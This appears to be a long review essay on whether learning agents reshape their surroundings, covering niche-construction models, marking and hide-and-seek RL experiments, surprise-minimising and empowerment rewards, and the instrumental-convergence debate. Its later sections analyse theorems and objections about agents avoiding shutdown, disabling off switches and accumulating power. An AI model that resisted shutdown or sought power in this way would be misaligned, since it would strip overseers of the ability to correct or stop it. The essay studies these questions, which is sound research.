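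best memory length ∝ √T

If the world flips 100 times less often, the best memory length is only 10 times longer. The misfit remaining at that length is proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling T halves it. Both results are approximations for worlds that flip rarely, and simulations come close to them.

Lee and colleagues then let the agent affect the flipping. The probability of a flip at each step becomes:

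(1/T) × [1 + αv² / ((h − h_E)² + v²)]

The fraction is largest when the agent's estimate h matches the true bias, and v sets how close the match has to be. The agent slows the flipping when α is negative (a stabiliser), speeds it up when α is positive (a destabiliser), and is passive when α is 0.

One set of values from the paper has T at 5, α at −0.95, v at 0.1 and a bias of 0.2. Without the agent, the world flips with probability 0.2 per step. If the agent's estimate is exactly right, the probability falls to 0.01, and the current state lasts an expected 100 steps instead of 5. If the estimate has the right strength but the wrong direction, the probability is still about 0.19. The agent therefore has to know the world's current state before it can keep the world in that state. Slower flipping then makes the estimate easier to keep accurate, which slows the flipping further.

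This agent's α is a fixed trait, like the construction gene in Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulation, so the agent does not decide to stabilise anything. The researchers ask whether natural selection would favour the trait.

### When should stabilisation evolve?

In the 2023 version, Lee and colleagues add three other costs to the misfit: the complexity of what the agent has to encode, the work of stabilising, and the precision of its senses. They predict that stabilisation will evolve when three conditions hold:

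1. Brain tissue is costly.
2. The environment is variable.
3. It is useful to be able to encode many different states of the environment.

In the model, misfit shrinks as 1/√T, which explains the second condition. An agent that makes its world flip a quarter as often removes ten times as much misfit if T starts at 100 as it does if T starts at 10,000, because there is little misfit to remove in a world that already flips rarely.

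The other two conditions depend on the complexity cost, which Lee and colleagues set at log₂(1 + 1/m) for a memory of m steps. It falls as memory gets longer, from 1 bit at one step to about 0.14 bits at ten. This is because the cost reflects how many different states an agent passes through in a short time, and an agent with a short memory passes through more of them as it constantly revises its estimate. In a steadier world, the agent can use a longer memory and has fewer changes to encode. Stabilisers do better as the weight on this cost increases, while a heavy weight on the work of stabilising favours destabilisers. The third condition has weaker support than the second, because the world in the main model has just two states to encode.

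Even when all three conditions hold, stabilisers can lose out to rivals that share the steadier world. In the 2024 version, a population made up entirely of stabilisers, with memories suited to the slow world they have made, can be invaded by passive agents. When a few passive agents appear, the world flips slightly more often, which leaves the stabilisers' memories slightly too long. Passive agents with shorter memories fit the world better, so they spread, which speeds up the flipping again, until no stabilisers remain. But stabilisers can also invade a passive population, so Lee and colleagues find no generally stable outcome when everyone shares the same world.

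The outcome changes if stabilisers can keep the benefit to themselves, as an animal does when it hides food. Each stabiliser then lives with the pace of change it has created, and those that slow their own surroundings most do best. Stabilisers take over the population and make their niches ever steadier. As in the 2009 model by Krakauer, Page and Erwin, the danger comes from rivals that benefit without doing the work.

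Free riders threaten a learning program less than they threaten these populations. A program alone in its world gets the whole benefit. Even among rivals, the argument about mismatched memories depends on the assumption that stabilisers cannot adjust their memories when the world speeds up, and a program that is still learning might be able to. If so, passive rivals would have an advantage only if stabilising took effort, and the question would again be whether the benefit to the agent itself outweighs that effort.

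Some agents do better by making the world less predictable. In the 2024 model, destabilisers can take over only if they impose the faster flipping on everyone, which leaves their competitors with memories that no longer suit the world. Similarly, Sotala notes that Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game on purpose, because a confusing position is harder for the opponent too and leaves more room for luck.

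## Do reinforcement learners change their environments without being told to?

The program in the fading-trail experiment could not avoid leaving marks. Chandrasekharan and Stewart set up a task in which agents could choose whether to leave marks, but lost time whenever they did.

### Paying to leave a mark

Stewart and Chandrasekharan, in *Simple Agents Learning to Add Useful Structures to the World*, put ten agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges join. One 3-by-3 patch is the agents' home and another is the target, which stands for a source of food. Each agent travels from home to the target and back, over and over. At every step it takes one of five actions:

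- move at random, either straight ahead or after a 45-degree turn
- move to the nearby square that seems most "home-like"
- move to the nearby square that seems most "target-like"
- stand still and make the current square more home-like
- stand still and make the current square more target-like

At first only the home is home-like and only the target is target-like. The marks fade over time and spread to neighbouring squares, like scents. An agent loses 1 point for every step, including steps spent marking, except the one that completes a round trip. It earns no points for making marks.

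The agents have no map and cannot plan. Each agent senses four things: how home-like its square is, how target-like it is (both on a four-level scale), whether the agent has reached the target yet, and how many steps ago it last made a mark (counted up to five). There are 192 possible combinations of these readings, and the agent learns an action for each through Q-learning. For example, it might learn to make a home mark when its square is strongly home-like, it is still looking for the target, and it made its last mark three steps ago.

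By the end of 1,000 steps, a round trip took about 150 steps, averaged over 100 runs. Stewart and Chandrasekharan then repeated the experiment without the two marking actions, and a trip took about 300 steps. The agents that could mark spent 58% of their time standing still to mark, so they moved for only about 60 steps per trip. They did slightly worse than those that couldn't early in the run, before the marks began to save them time.

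Two of the five actions make marks, so an agent that chose at random would spend 40% of its time marking. Learning raised that share by only 18 percentage points, to 58%. The agents also learned when to mark and when to follow the marks.

The agents' short horizon makes the result harder to explain. Their discount factor was 0.5, so a saving ten steps away counted for less than a thousandth of its full value. By the break-even calculation, they should hardly ever make a mark that helps them only dozens of steps later. Stewart and Chandrasekharan explain the result by saying that marks shorten some trips and learning then reinforces both the shorter paths and the marking that produced them. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead, so even a tiny benefit could be enough to favor marking.

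The agents may have made marks partly because marked squares resembled home, and only partly because the marks shortened later trips. Q-learning attached its estimates to what an agent sensed, which did not always reliably indicate where it was. Trips end at home, where the squares are strongly home-like, so strongly home-like squares would tend to get better estimates. An agent that marks an ordinary square makes it more like home, which immediately puts the agent in a situation with a better estimate. Runs with several discount factors could help separate the two explanations.

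### Where the learning failed

Stewart and Chandrasekharan first gave their agents more ordinary movements: go forward, turn left and turn right. To make these useful, they added sensors for the squares ahead and to each side. These agents never learned to make marks. Agents learned to do so only after the researchers combined the small movements into larger actions such as "follow target-like things", which left less for the agents to discover.

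The successful version was also fragile. Q-learning brought no significant improvement if the agents could make only one kind of mark, or if they lost any one of their sensors. For example, an agent that couldn't sense how long ago it had last made a mark benefited little from being able to make marks.

Internal memory was even harder to learn. In *The Origin of Epistemic Structures and Proto-representations*, Chandrasekharan and Stewart replaced the agents' built-in record of whether they had reached the target with one bit of memory that the agents had to set themselves. They tried many variations, and all failed. One random action at the wrong moment could flip the bit and send the agent the wrong way. A scent spread over many squares can survive an occasional mistake, which may be one reason the agents learned to mark the world more easily than to remember. The researchers later got agents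 to learn a more robust kind of internal trace.

### Agents that stop marking

The original study used short runs. *Recombinant building* (Shinde, Agrawal and Chandrasekharan, 2019) repeated it with a million steps per run and a rate of random exploration that fell over time. In all 100 runs, some of the agents eventually stopped making marks and only followed those that others had left, usually after about 10,000 steps. These free riders made more trips than the agents that still marked, and the group collected more food because its members spent less time standing still. Enough agents kept marking to maintain the trails.

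The free riders provide some of the best evidence that the agents marked for the sake of the benefit. They stopped marking when other agents' marks nearly guaranteed them that benefit. An agent whose marks were only a by-product of its other behaviour would have had no reason to stop. This does not show that the agents planned anything, because a reflex could produce the same result.

Shinde and colleagues also ran three versions in which the agents could store traces in a small internal network as well as mark the grid. They expected agents to combine the two methods, but found no sign of it. In most successful runs, the agents just marked the grid and followed the marks. They arrived at this strategy in only 57, 55 and 29 of the 100 runs. In those runs they collected about 125 to 132 units of food per 1,000 steps, compared with about 2 in the others. Marking would have been just as useful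 in the failed runs, but the agents had more possible behaviours to search through and often missed it.

### Following a trail and making one

An agent that benefits from marks may be good at using them but not at making them. Martin and colleagues provide a way to compare the two skills. Their theorem about artifacts applies regardless of who made the mark, and they painted fixed markings on the grid before they let programs leave their own trails.

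In one experiment, the researchers painted the shortest path to the goal. In another, they used a path eight steps longer than necessary, a misleading path that headed for the goal and then veered away, a random path, and a set of geometric landmarks. In the third, the program left its own fading trail. The table gives the average number of times a simple Q-learning program reached the goal in 30 runs. The columns show how many weights (adjustable numbers) the program had for each possible move.

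| What the program could see | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, a program with 16 weights per move reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path, and about as often as one with 400. A few weights are enough to represent a rule such as "keep to the line", whereas navigating by faint specks takes many more. The larger programs also did well with the misleading path, so they cannot simply have been following it to its end.

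The program's own trail helped much less. At 256 weights, it increased the number of successes by 11%, compared with 42% for the painted shortest path. At 576 weights, the increase was 4%. A program with a trail did significantly better than a larger one without a trail only at 256 weights. Even that comparison favoured the trail, because the larger program, with 400 weights, had done worse without a trail than the 256-weight program.

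Martin and colleagues also tested a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which makes its estimates with a neural network and learns from a large store of past experiences. Most of the DQNs did better when they could see the shortest path. But DQN could not learn a good policy when it made the trail itself, because its stored experiences came from times when the trail lay elsewhere. A method that relies on old experience may do badly when the learner's own changes to its surroundings make some of that experience out of date.

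### Hide-and-seek

Some agents have learned to make much more elaborate changes than leaving marks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mainly at the AI company OpenAI, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

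At each step, every hider earned 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. There were no other rewards apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, so touching a box or ramp earned nothing. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects.

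At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. Each team then learned a series of ways to use the objects:

1. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
2. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and climbed in.
3. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
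4. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter. The simulation allowed an agent to push a box along while standing on top of it.
5. Hiders then learned to lock every box in place before building a shelter.

Locking the ramps and spare boxes is a clear case of stabilisation, because it reduced what the seekers could change and so made the rest of the game safer for the hiders. The hiders did this during the preparation phase, when no action could earn an immediate reward, so the behaviour must have depended on later reward.

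The order of events also suggests that training favoured these changes because of what they achieved. Hiders could lock ramps from the first game, but they began to do it consistently only after seekers had started using ramps to get in, which made locking them useful. The behaviour followed within about 10 million games. Longer training might have produced the same behaviour anyway, but three separate training runs went through the same stages.

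Baker and colleagues write that the agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". But a habit reinforced over a hundred million games could produce the same shelters without any planning. One test for planning, which the researchers did not try, would be to suddenly make the shelters useless, for instance by letting the seekers see through boxes, and give the hiders enough information to realise it.

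Learning depended on the training conditions. The standard system needed 132 million games before the hiders learned to defend against ramps. With a quarter of the standard experience per update, or less, training never reached that stage. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the layout of rooms and objects varied less. Competition also mattered, because each team's success gave the other a new problem, whereas an agent alone with some boxes might never have had a reason to move them.

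### Agents that already know what a shelter is

*AgentGarten* (2026), a more recent technical report from the developer MirroS, returns to hide-and-seek with agents based on large pretrained models. The agents see the world through generated images. After each round, they work out what went wrong and write advice in a "playbook", which the next round's agents inherit and revise. They learned to build shelters and use ramps in about four rounds, whereas conventional RL needed millions of games.

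Baker and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge of boxes or ramps, so their shelters are evidence of what reward alone can produce. A pretrained model's training data already includes shelters and ramps, and quite possibly descriptions of the 2019 experiment. *AgentGarten* describes its agents as turning abstract knowledge of space and tools into physical action, so its results are weaker evidence that agents can discover environment shaping by learning from reward. But they show that an agent with enough general knowledge can skip most of the trial and error that might otherwise prevent it from shaping its environment.

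### Rewarding an agent for predictability

All the agents so far earned reward for completing a task or winning a game. Other researchers have rewarded agents for keeping their surroundings orderly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents a higher reward for states that were more familiar. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and its reward is:

r(s) = log p(s)

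Here p(s) is the probability that the agent's current model assigns to state s. The agent updates this model at every step, based on the states it has already met in the same attempt. Suppose it models each square of a Tetris board separately, and one square has been empty 90% of the time. Finding that square empty again adds ln 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward, while finding it full adds ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The agent therefore earns the most reward when the board keeps looking the same.

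The agent can increase its reward by reaching states that are already familiar or by making a set of states familiar so that they are less surprising later. The benefit of the second approach can be delayed. In a simulated haunted house, for example, an agent could escape its pursuers by finding a door whose position changed between attempts. Searching for the door exposed the agent to more surprise at first, but it encountered much less once it was in a safe room. SMiRL agents learned to find the door only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

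In Tetris, SMiRL agents learned to clear rows so well that they stopped losing, even though they received no points for clearing rows or surviving. They did as well as agents that were directly penalized for losing. In two scenarios based on the video game *Doom*, they learned to avoid fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to keep their balance on a pedestal while objects flew at them.

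Only some of these behaviors shape the environment. A Tetris agent that clears a row makes a lasting change to the board, but a robot that braces itself adjusts its own body, and an agent that walks into a safe room changes its own location. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter from the weather, but none of their experiments gave an agent the chance to build one.

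### The dark-room objection

SMiRL is inspired by neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which describes living things as minimising surprise. Critics object that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would surprise it and it would do nothing useful. Since real animals explore, play and look for food, the critics conclude that avoiding surprise cannot be what drives them.

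Friston and others reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution has led animals to expect to be fed, warm and active. An animal that stayed in a dark room would soon be hungry, which is very surprising given those expectations.

This reply saves the principle, but only by making the creature's goals part of its expectations. In one SMiRL experiment, for example, Berseth and colleagues started a Tetris agent with a false history of boards chosen by a user, which showed a box pattern in one case and a checkerboard in another. The agent then arranged its falling pieces to resemble the pattern. The chosen history worked as an instruction, and the objective of avoiding surprise explained only why the agent followed it. To predict what such an agent will do to its surroundings, we therefore have to know what it expects to find there.

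Berseth and colleagues give a different answer. They argue that an agent's environment usually keeps changing on its own. Weather changes, enemies arrive and Tetris pieces keep falling. An agent that does nothing will keep being surprised, so agents have to act skilfully to keep things orderly. Berseth and colleagues accept that in a static world their agents may find a trivial solution.

To see which games were already disorderly, the researchers also took nine games and compared the variety of states under random play with the variety under SMiRL and under a method that seeks out novelty. In Tetris, seeking novelty raised their measure of variety by only 1.5, while SMiRL lowered it by 11.9. Random play already produced almost as much disorder as possible. In *Berzerk*, seeking novelty raised the measure by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by 2.9. Little happened in that game unless the agent made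 it happen, so SMiRL had little disorder to remove. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most of the Atari games used to test RL, because those games are more like *Berzerk*.

Their answer therefore limits the objection to quiet worlds. It also suggests that a surprise-avoiding agent that can build has a reason to make a dark room if its world lacks one. The robot's shelter in the cartoon is such a room, and whether it seems sensible or useless depends on what else the robot needs to do.

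Berseth and colleagues note that the agent's behaviour also depends strongly on which observations the designers include. An agent that sees only through a camera could avoid a great deal of surprise by covering the lens, without making the world any more orderly.

### Rewarding an agent for control

An agent could instead earn reward for being able to affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, called empowerment, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). The empowerment of a state s over n steps is:

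E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of n actions starting from s, and S′ is the state where the agent ends up. I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits that knowing the actions gives about the final state. "Max" means that the formula uses the way of choosing among the actions that gives the highest value. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

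A hypothetical agent can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and its empowerment is measured only by its position. On open floor it can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach two, which gives 1 bit. Removing one of the blocks around the dead end would let it reach three positions and raise its empowerment to about 1.6 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore gain by removing the block even if it had no destination.

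Empowerment is also higher where actions have reliable effects. If a floor were so slippery that every action sent the agent to a random square, its empowerment would be zero, because its choice would not affect where it landed. Empowerment would also be zero in a locked dark cell where the agent could reach only one position. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore avoid the dark room that might satisfy a surprise minimiser.

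Salge, Glackin and Polani applied empowerment to building in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Their agents lived in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the video game *Minecraft* and had no task. They rearranged the blocks into structures that depended on what their bodies could do. The program worked out empowerment by simulating samples of possible action sequences, so the agents relied on a model of their world. Their building is therefore not evidence that trial and error would lead to the same behaviour.

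### Why these rewards do not settle what a task reward produces

A SMiRL agent keeps its surroundings orderly because its designers reward it for order, and an empowered agent opens up its surroundings because its designers reward it for having options. These experiments show that an agent can learn or calculate how to shape its environment when its reward measures something close to that shaping. They don't show whether an agent with some other reward, such as points for delivering parcels, would find order or control useful enough to pursue.

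For comparison, Berseth and colleagues tested two methods that reward an agent for surprise. In Tetris, these novelty-seeking agents piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. The humanoid robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, and rolled around on a treadmill. The environments were the same as for the SMiRL agents, but reversing the reward reversed the direction in which the agents changed them. If learning agents have a general tendency to stabilise their surroundings, it was too weak to show up against a reward for novelty.

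Berseth and colleagues' Tetris experiments provide some evidence about agents trained on task reward. The agents they used for comparison received a penalty for losing and no reward for order, but they still learned to keep the board under control because a crowded board ends the game.

Berseth and colleagues also added a weighted SMiRL term to the task reward. This sped up learning in several tasks where unusual events tend to be bad, such as walking without falling over. A household robot with the same extra term would have a reason to keep its surroundings predictable even when the household didn't need it to, and this could include trying to make people's behavior more predictable.

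### How far do small worlds generalise?

The experiments with task rewards show that reinforcement learners can learn to change their surroundings without being rewarded for it. But for several reasons, it does not follow that most learners will.

The researchers chose worlds in which shaping was possible and useful. They gave agents actions for marking squares or locking boxes, and often published the work because something interesting happened. None of them took a broad sample of ordinary tasks and counted how often shaping appeared. Shinde and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate. Their agents always learned to use marks in the simplest version of the task, but did so in only 29 of 100 runs in the most complicated version. Those results cover one task and one learning method.

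Resets also limit what we can learn from these worlds. In hide-and-seek, each new game clears away the shelters, so a hider can benefit from its work for at most 144 steps. In a world that never resets, a lasting change could keep saving the agent effort for its whole life, and much larger projects would save more effort than they took.

Learning is harder in such worlds, however. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents on five tasks, including hunting deer and making salads, without returning them to a starting point. The agents struggled in static versions of these worlds. In the salad task, they got stuck in corners and rarely earned any reward. Agents learned much better when the world kept changing by itself, for example when the deer wandered at random, and they still did better when tested in the static versions.

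Co-Reyes and colleagues use the phrase "environment shaping" for changes that designers make to help an agent learn, such as putting food nearby at the start. Their results also matter for agents that shape their own environments. Simple learners often fail to learn anything in the setting where a lasting change would be most useful. And if a changing world helps an agent learn, an agent that stabilises its surroundings too early could deprive itself of experience it needs. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

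Larger worlds could make agents either more or less likely to learn to change their surroundings. They offer many more things to change, some of which would be very useful, but also many more useless actions to try first. Stewart and Chandrasekharan's agents failed once marking required them to combine smaller movements, and Baker and colleagues' agents needed tens of millions of games to discover shelters. An agent that learned only by trial and error in the physical world could not make nearly that many attempts.

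Pretrained agents face less of this difficulty because they already know many ways to change a world, so the number of failed attempts in older experiments is a poor guide to what they will do. Whether they change their surroundings probably depends more on whether doing so helps with the task, and theorems about power are meant to establish how often it does. The small worlds also consist mostly of boxes, scents and falling blocks, which stay where an agent puts them, whereas other agents that learn may respond to being steered. Hide-and-seek suggests how they might respond. Each time the hiders secured their surroundings, the seekers eventually found another way in, until the hiders locked every box they had time to reach.

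## Does having a goal give an agent a general reason to control its surroundings?

A robot with a flat battery can't deliver parcels, tidy a kitchen or do anything else. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like this. It holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that capable agents are likely to pursue them, whatever else they want. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the intermediate goals that they and others have proposed, including staying in operation, gaining resources and information, improving one's own thinking and keeping options open. Another is to keep the same final goal, because an agent that wants more paperclips will probably get fewer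 if someone reprograms it to want fewer.

Some of these goals would give an agent a reason to shape its environment. Stockpiling materials or disabling its off switch makes a lasting change to the agent's surroundings, whereas learning to think better changes only the agent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
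2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those intermediate goals.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

An agent with several goals may not pursue everything that would help it achieve some of them. Thorstad points out that money helps with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

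### What "most goals" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions, where a reward function assigns a number to each state of the world.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it turns left, it reaches state A and stays there forever. If it turns right, it enters a hall with doors to B, C and D, and it can stay forever in whichever it chooses. The agent wants the highest average reward over an unlimited future, so only its final state matters.

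There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, one to each. A has the highest reward in 6 of them, and B, C or D has it in the other 18. Turning right is therefore best in three-quarters of the cases, and the same is true of any four different rewards.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. They count each shuffle equally, although they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to choose some than others.

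Their proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any case in which A is best into one in which B is best. Each case that favours turning left is therefore matched by one that favours turning right, so turning left can't be best in more cases than turning right. For the proof to apply more generally, the options that follow one action must include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, strengthens the result for one small environment from at least half of the shuffles to at least three-quarters. They suggest that in a larger environment, such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

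Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can no longer affect it. The average is over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, power at A is 1/2, because the agent can only get A's reward. In the hall it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

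Keeping options open matters only to an agent that looks far enough ahead. With γ at 0, the agent at the fork ignores the three doors and compares only the reward for A with the reward for standing in the hall, and each is equally likely to be higher.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to shutdown, which designers often represent as a state like A that the agent can never leave. Agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid such a state because most shuffles put the highest reward somewhere else. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their results cover optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

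### Keeping options open and stabilising can conflict

An agent can control its surroundings by keeping many outcomes within reach or by fixing one outcome in place. Suppose a machine has three settings and, at each step, a one-in-five chance of slipping to one of the other two. The agent can always put it back on the next step, so an agent with a favourite setting gets it five-sixths of the time. If the rewards for the settings are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's power over a long horizon is about 0.69.

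The agent could stabilise the machine in two ways. It could fit a catch that stops the slipping but still lets the agent change the setting, which would raise the agent's power to 0.75. Or it could weld the machine at one setting, which would reduce the agent's power to 0.5, because the weld would be useless or harmful for most of the goals the agent might have had.

But an agent already knows its own goal. If its reward depends only on the machine's setting, welding the machine at its favourite setting gives it that setting all the time instead of five-sixths of the time. So if such agents can't fit a catch, each one with a clear favourite gains by welding the machine there, even though welding reduces power as Turner and colleagues measure it. These agents all have a reason to weld the machine, but not all at the same setting.

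The theorem therefore supports only changes that add or protect options, such as the locks in hide-and-seek, which the hiders could undo but the seekers could not. It does not support irreversible changes that suit one goal, such as the weld, although an agent with a settled goal may gain most from those. An agent that expects its goal to change has more reason to prefer the catch.

### From a goal to a variable

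Turner and colleagues' theorem is about what many possible goals have in common. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out whether an agent with a known goal has a reason to influence a particular thing. In these diagrams, one node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and the rest for other relevant factors. An arrow shows that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

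Take a delivery robot that can prop open a door:

decision → door → parcels delivered

decision → parcels delivered

door → office temperature

weather → parcels delivered

The diagram has a direct arrow from the decision to the parcels because propping the door takes time. The robot can have an instrumental control incentive on the door, since a path runs from its decision through the door to the parcels. It can't have one on the office temperature, because the temperature it affects has no effect on deliveries, or on the weather, because it can't change the weather even though better weather would help.

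An incentive requires such a path, and Everitt and colleagues proved that wherever such a path exists, at least some numbers create an incentive. In this example, suppose the robot delivers 10 parcels a day with the door shut and 14 with it open, and propping the door open takes as long as delivering 1 parcel. The robot does best by propping the door open and delivering 13. If it spent the same time but the door stayed shut, it would deliver 9. The open door accounts for the difference, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive.

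Now suppose that the latch is stiff, and propping the door open takes as long as delivering 5 parcels. The robot would deliver 9 parcels if it propped the door and 10 if it didn't, so it should leave the door shut. But the incentive remains under the formal definition, because an open door would still raise deliveries from 10 to 14 if opening it took no time. So even a perfect agent can have an incentive to control something and sensibly leave it alone.

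A learning agent may also fail to act on an incentive because it never discovers the benefit, as happened in many of the runs by Shinde and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues warn that their diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that whoever draws one must already know which variables affect which. The diagrams can also be used to analyze recommender systems, where the variable might be a user's opinion, and to help designers who want to remove an incentive by changing the objective.

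### The critics' case

Bostrom and Omohundro were concerned with very capable AI, and many later writers have used their thesis to argue that such systems might take control from humanity. Thorstad objects that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish the third claim, which that argument depends on.

One informal defence begins with misalignment, where an AI system has goals its designers would not want. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is easy to imagine and often harmless, as when a system cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe would require the system to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or to value something else enough to outweigh that harm.

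Supporters point to agents that learned the wrong goal. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, instead collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers such systems too simple to be a guide to advanced AI, and notes that language models understand what people mean much better. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and explained why. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act when pursuing a goal over many steps.

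Thorstad also makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem in the argument about catastrophe. One is that the theorem supports a different conclusion. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make an agent that already wants to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the agent would want to do so. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with benevolence, since an agent that wants to save whales has more power when it is better placed to save them.

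Another objection is that designers could remove the danger by changing the shutdown state. Suppose they replaced A, at the fork, with a "Dreamland" of ten states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. The highest reward would then be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, so by the same kind of counting, most agents should go there and stay. If they would, designers have an easy solution. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the ten states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

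Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about real goals by shuffling them. Suppose someone would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Swapping the values they place on these two acts would make them favour robbery, but it does not follow that they could easily have become a robber, or that inventing more crimes would make this likelier. People do not acquire their values through upbringing and moral learning by a random draw from the possible shuffles, and AI systems do not acquire their goals through training that way either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say their result is a guide to an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known, and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

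The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a related argument he calls "instrumental divergence". *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) summarises it as the idea that agents with different goals may naturally pursue different intermediate strategies. Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But according to Thorstad, he argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also argues that a bias towards preserving options is different from a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. An agent might avoid locking a door it could use later, but not post a guard to stop others from locking it. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they want.

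These criticisms weaken the general claim about environment shaping less than they weaken the argument about catastrophe. An agent can shape its surroundings without disempowering anyone, so a general tendency to do so requires only a version of the second claim. But the objection about shuffled goals applies to ordinary shaping too. The delivery robot has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't deliver anything while switched off, regardless of how many end states are possible. Researchers would have to examine the goals that people train systems to pursue to find out how general such reasons are. Many of those goals require a working agent and a usable environment, but the specific changes that help will differ from task to task.

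### A limited defence

Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis. The earlier theorems about power assume particular kinds of goal, such as a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. Tarsney instead models the agent's choices as a tree of decisions and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent may value the outcomes in any way, as long as it picks the option with the highest expected value. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws the agent's values at random without favouring any outcome over another.

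Within this framework, Tarsney shows that power counts as a convergent goal under several definitions, though to different degrees. But he proves that no such goal can rank every pair of options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power may not help predict what they do.

Whether most agents prefer dependable control over a few outcomes or unreliable control over many depends on how demanding their goals are. In an invented example with five outcomes, one option guarantees the agent a choice between outcomes A and B. The other gives it a 50% chance to choose among all five, and otherwise an outcome picked at random. An agent that wants exactly one outcome has a 60% chance of getting it with the risky option, so it should take the sure option if it wants A or B and the risky one if it wants any of the other three. But an agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should always take the sure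 option, which lets it avoid that outcome every time, compared with 90% of the time under the risky one.

Tarsney finds the thesis more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a chance of near-absolute power. If one option lets an agent bring about whatever it likes, people have much less room to disagree about which option gives it more power. Few learning systems in experiments so far have had such an option.

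### What does training select?

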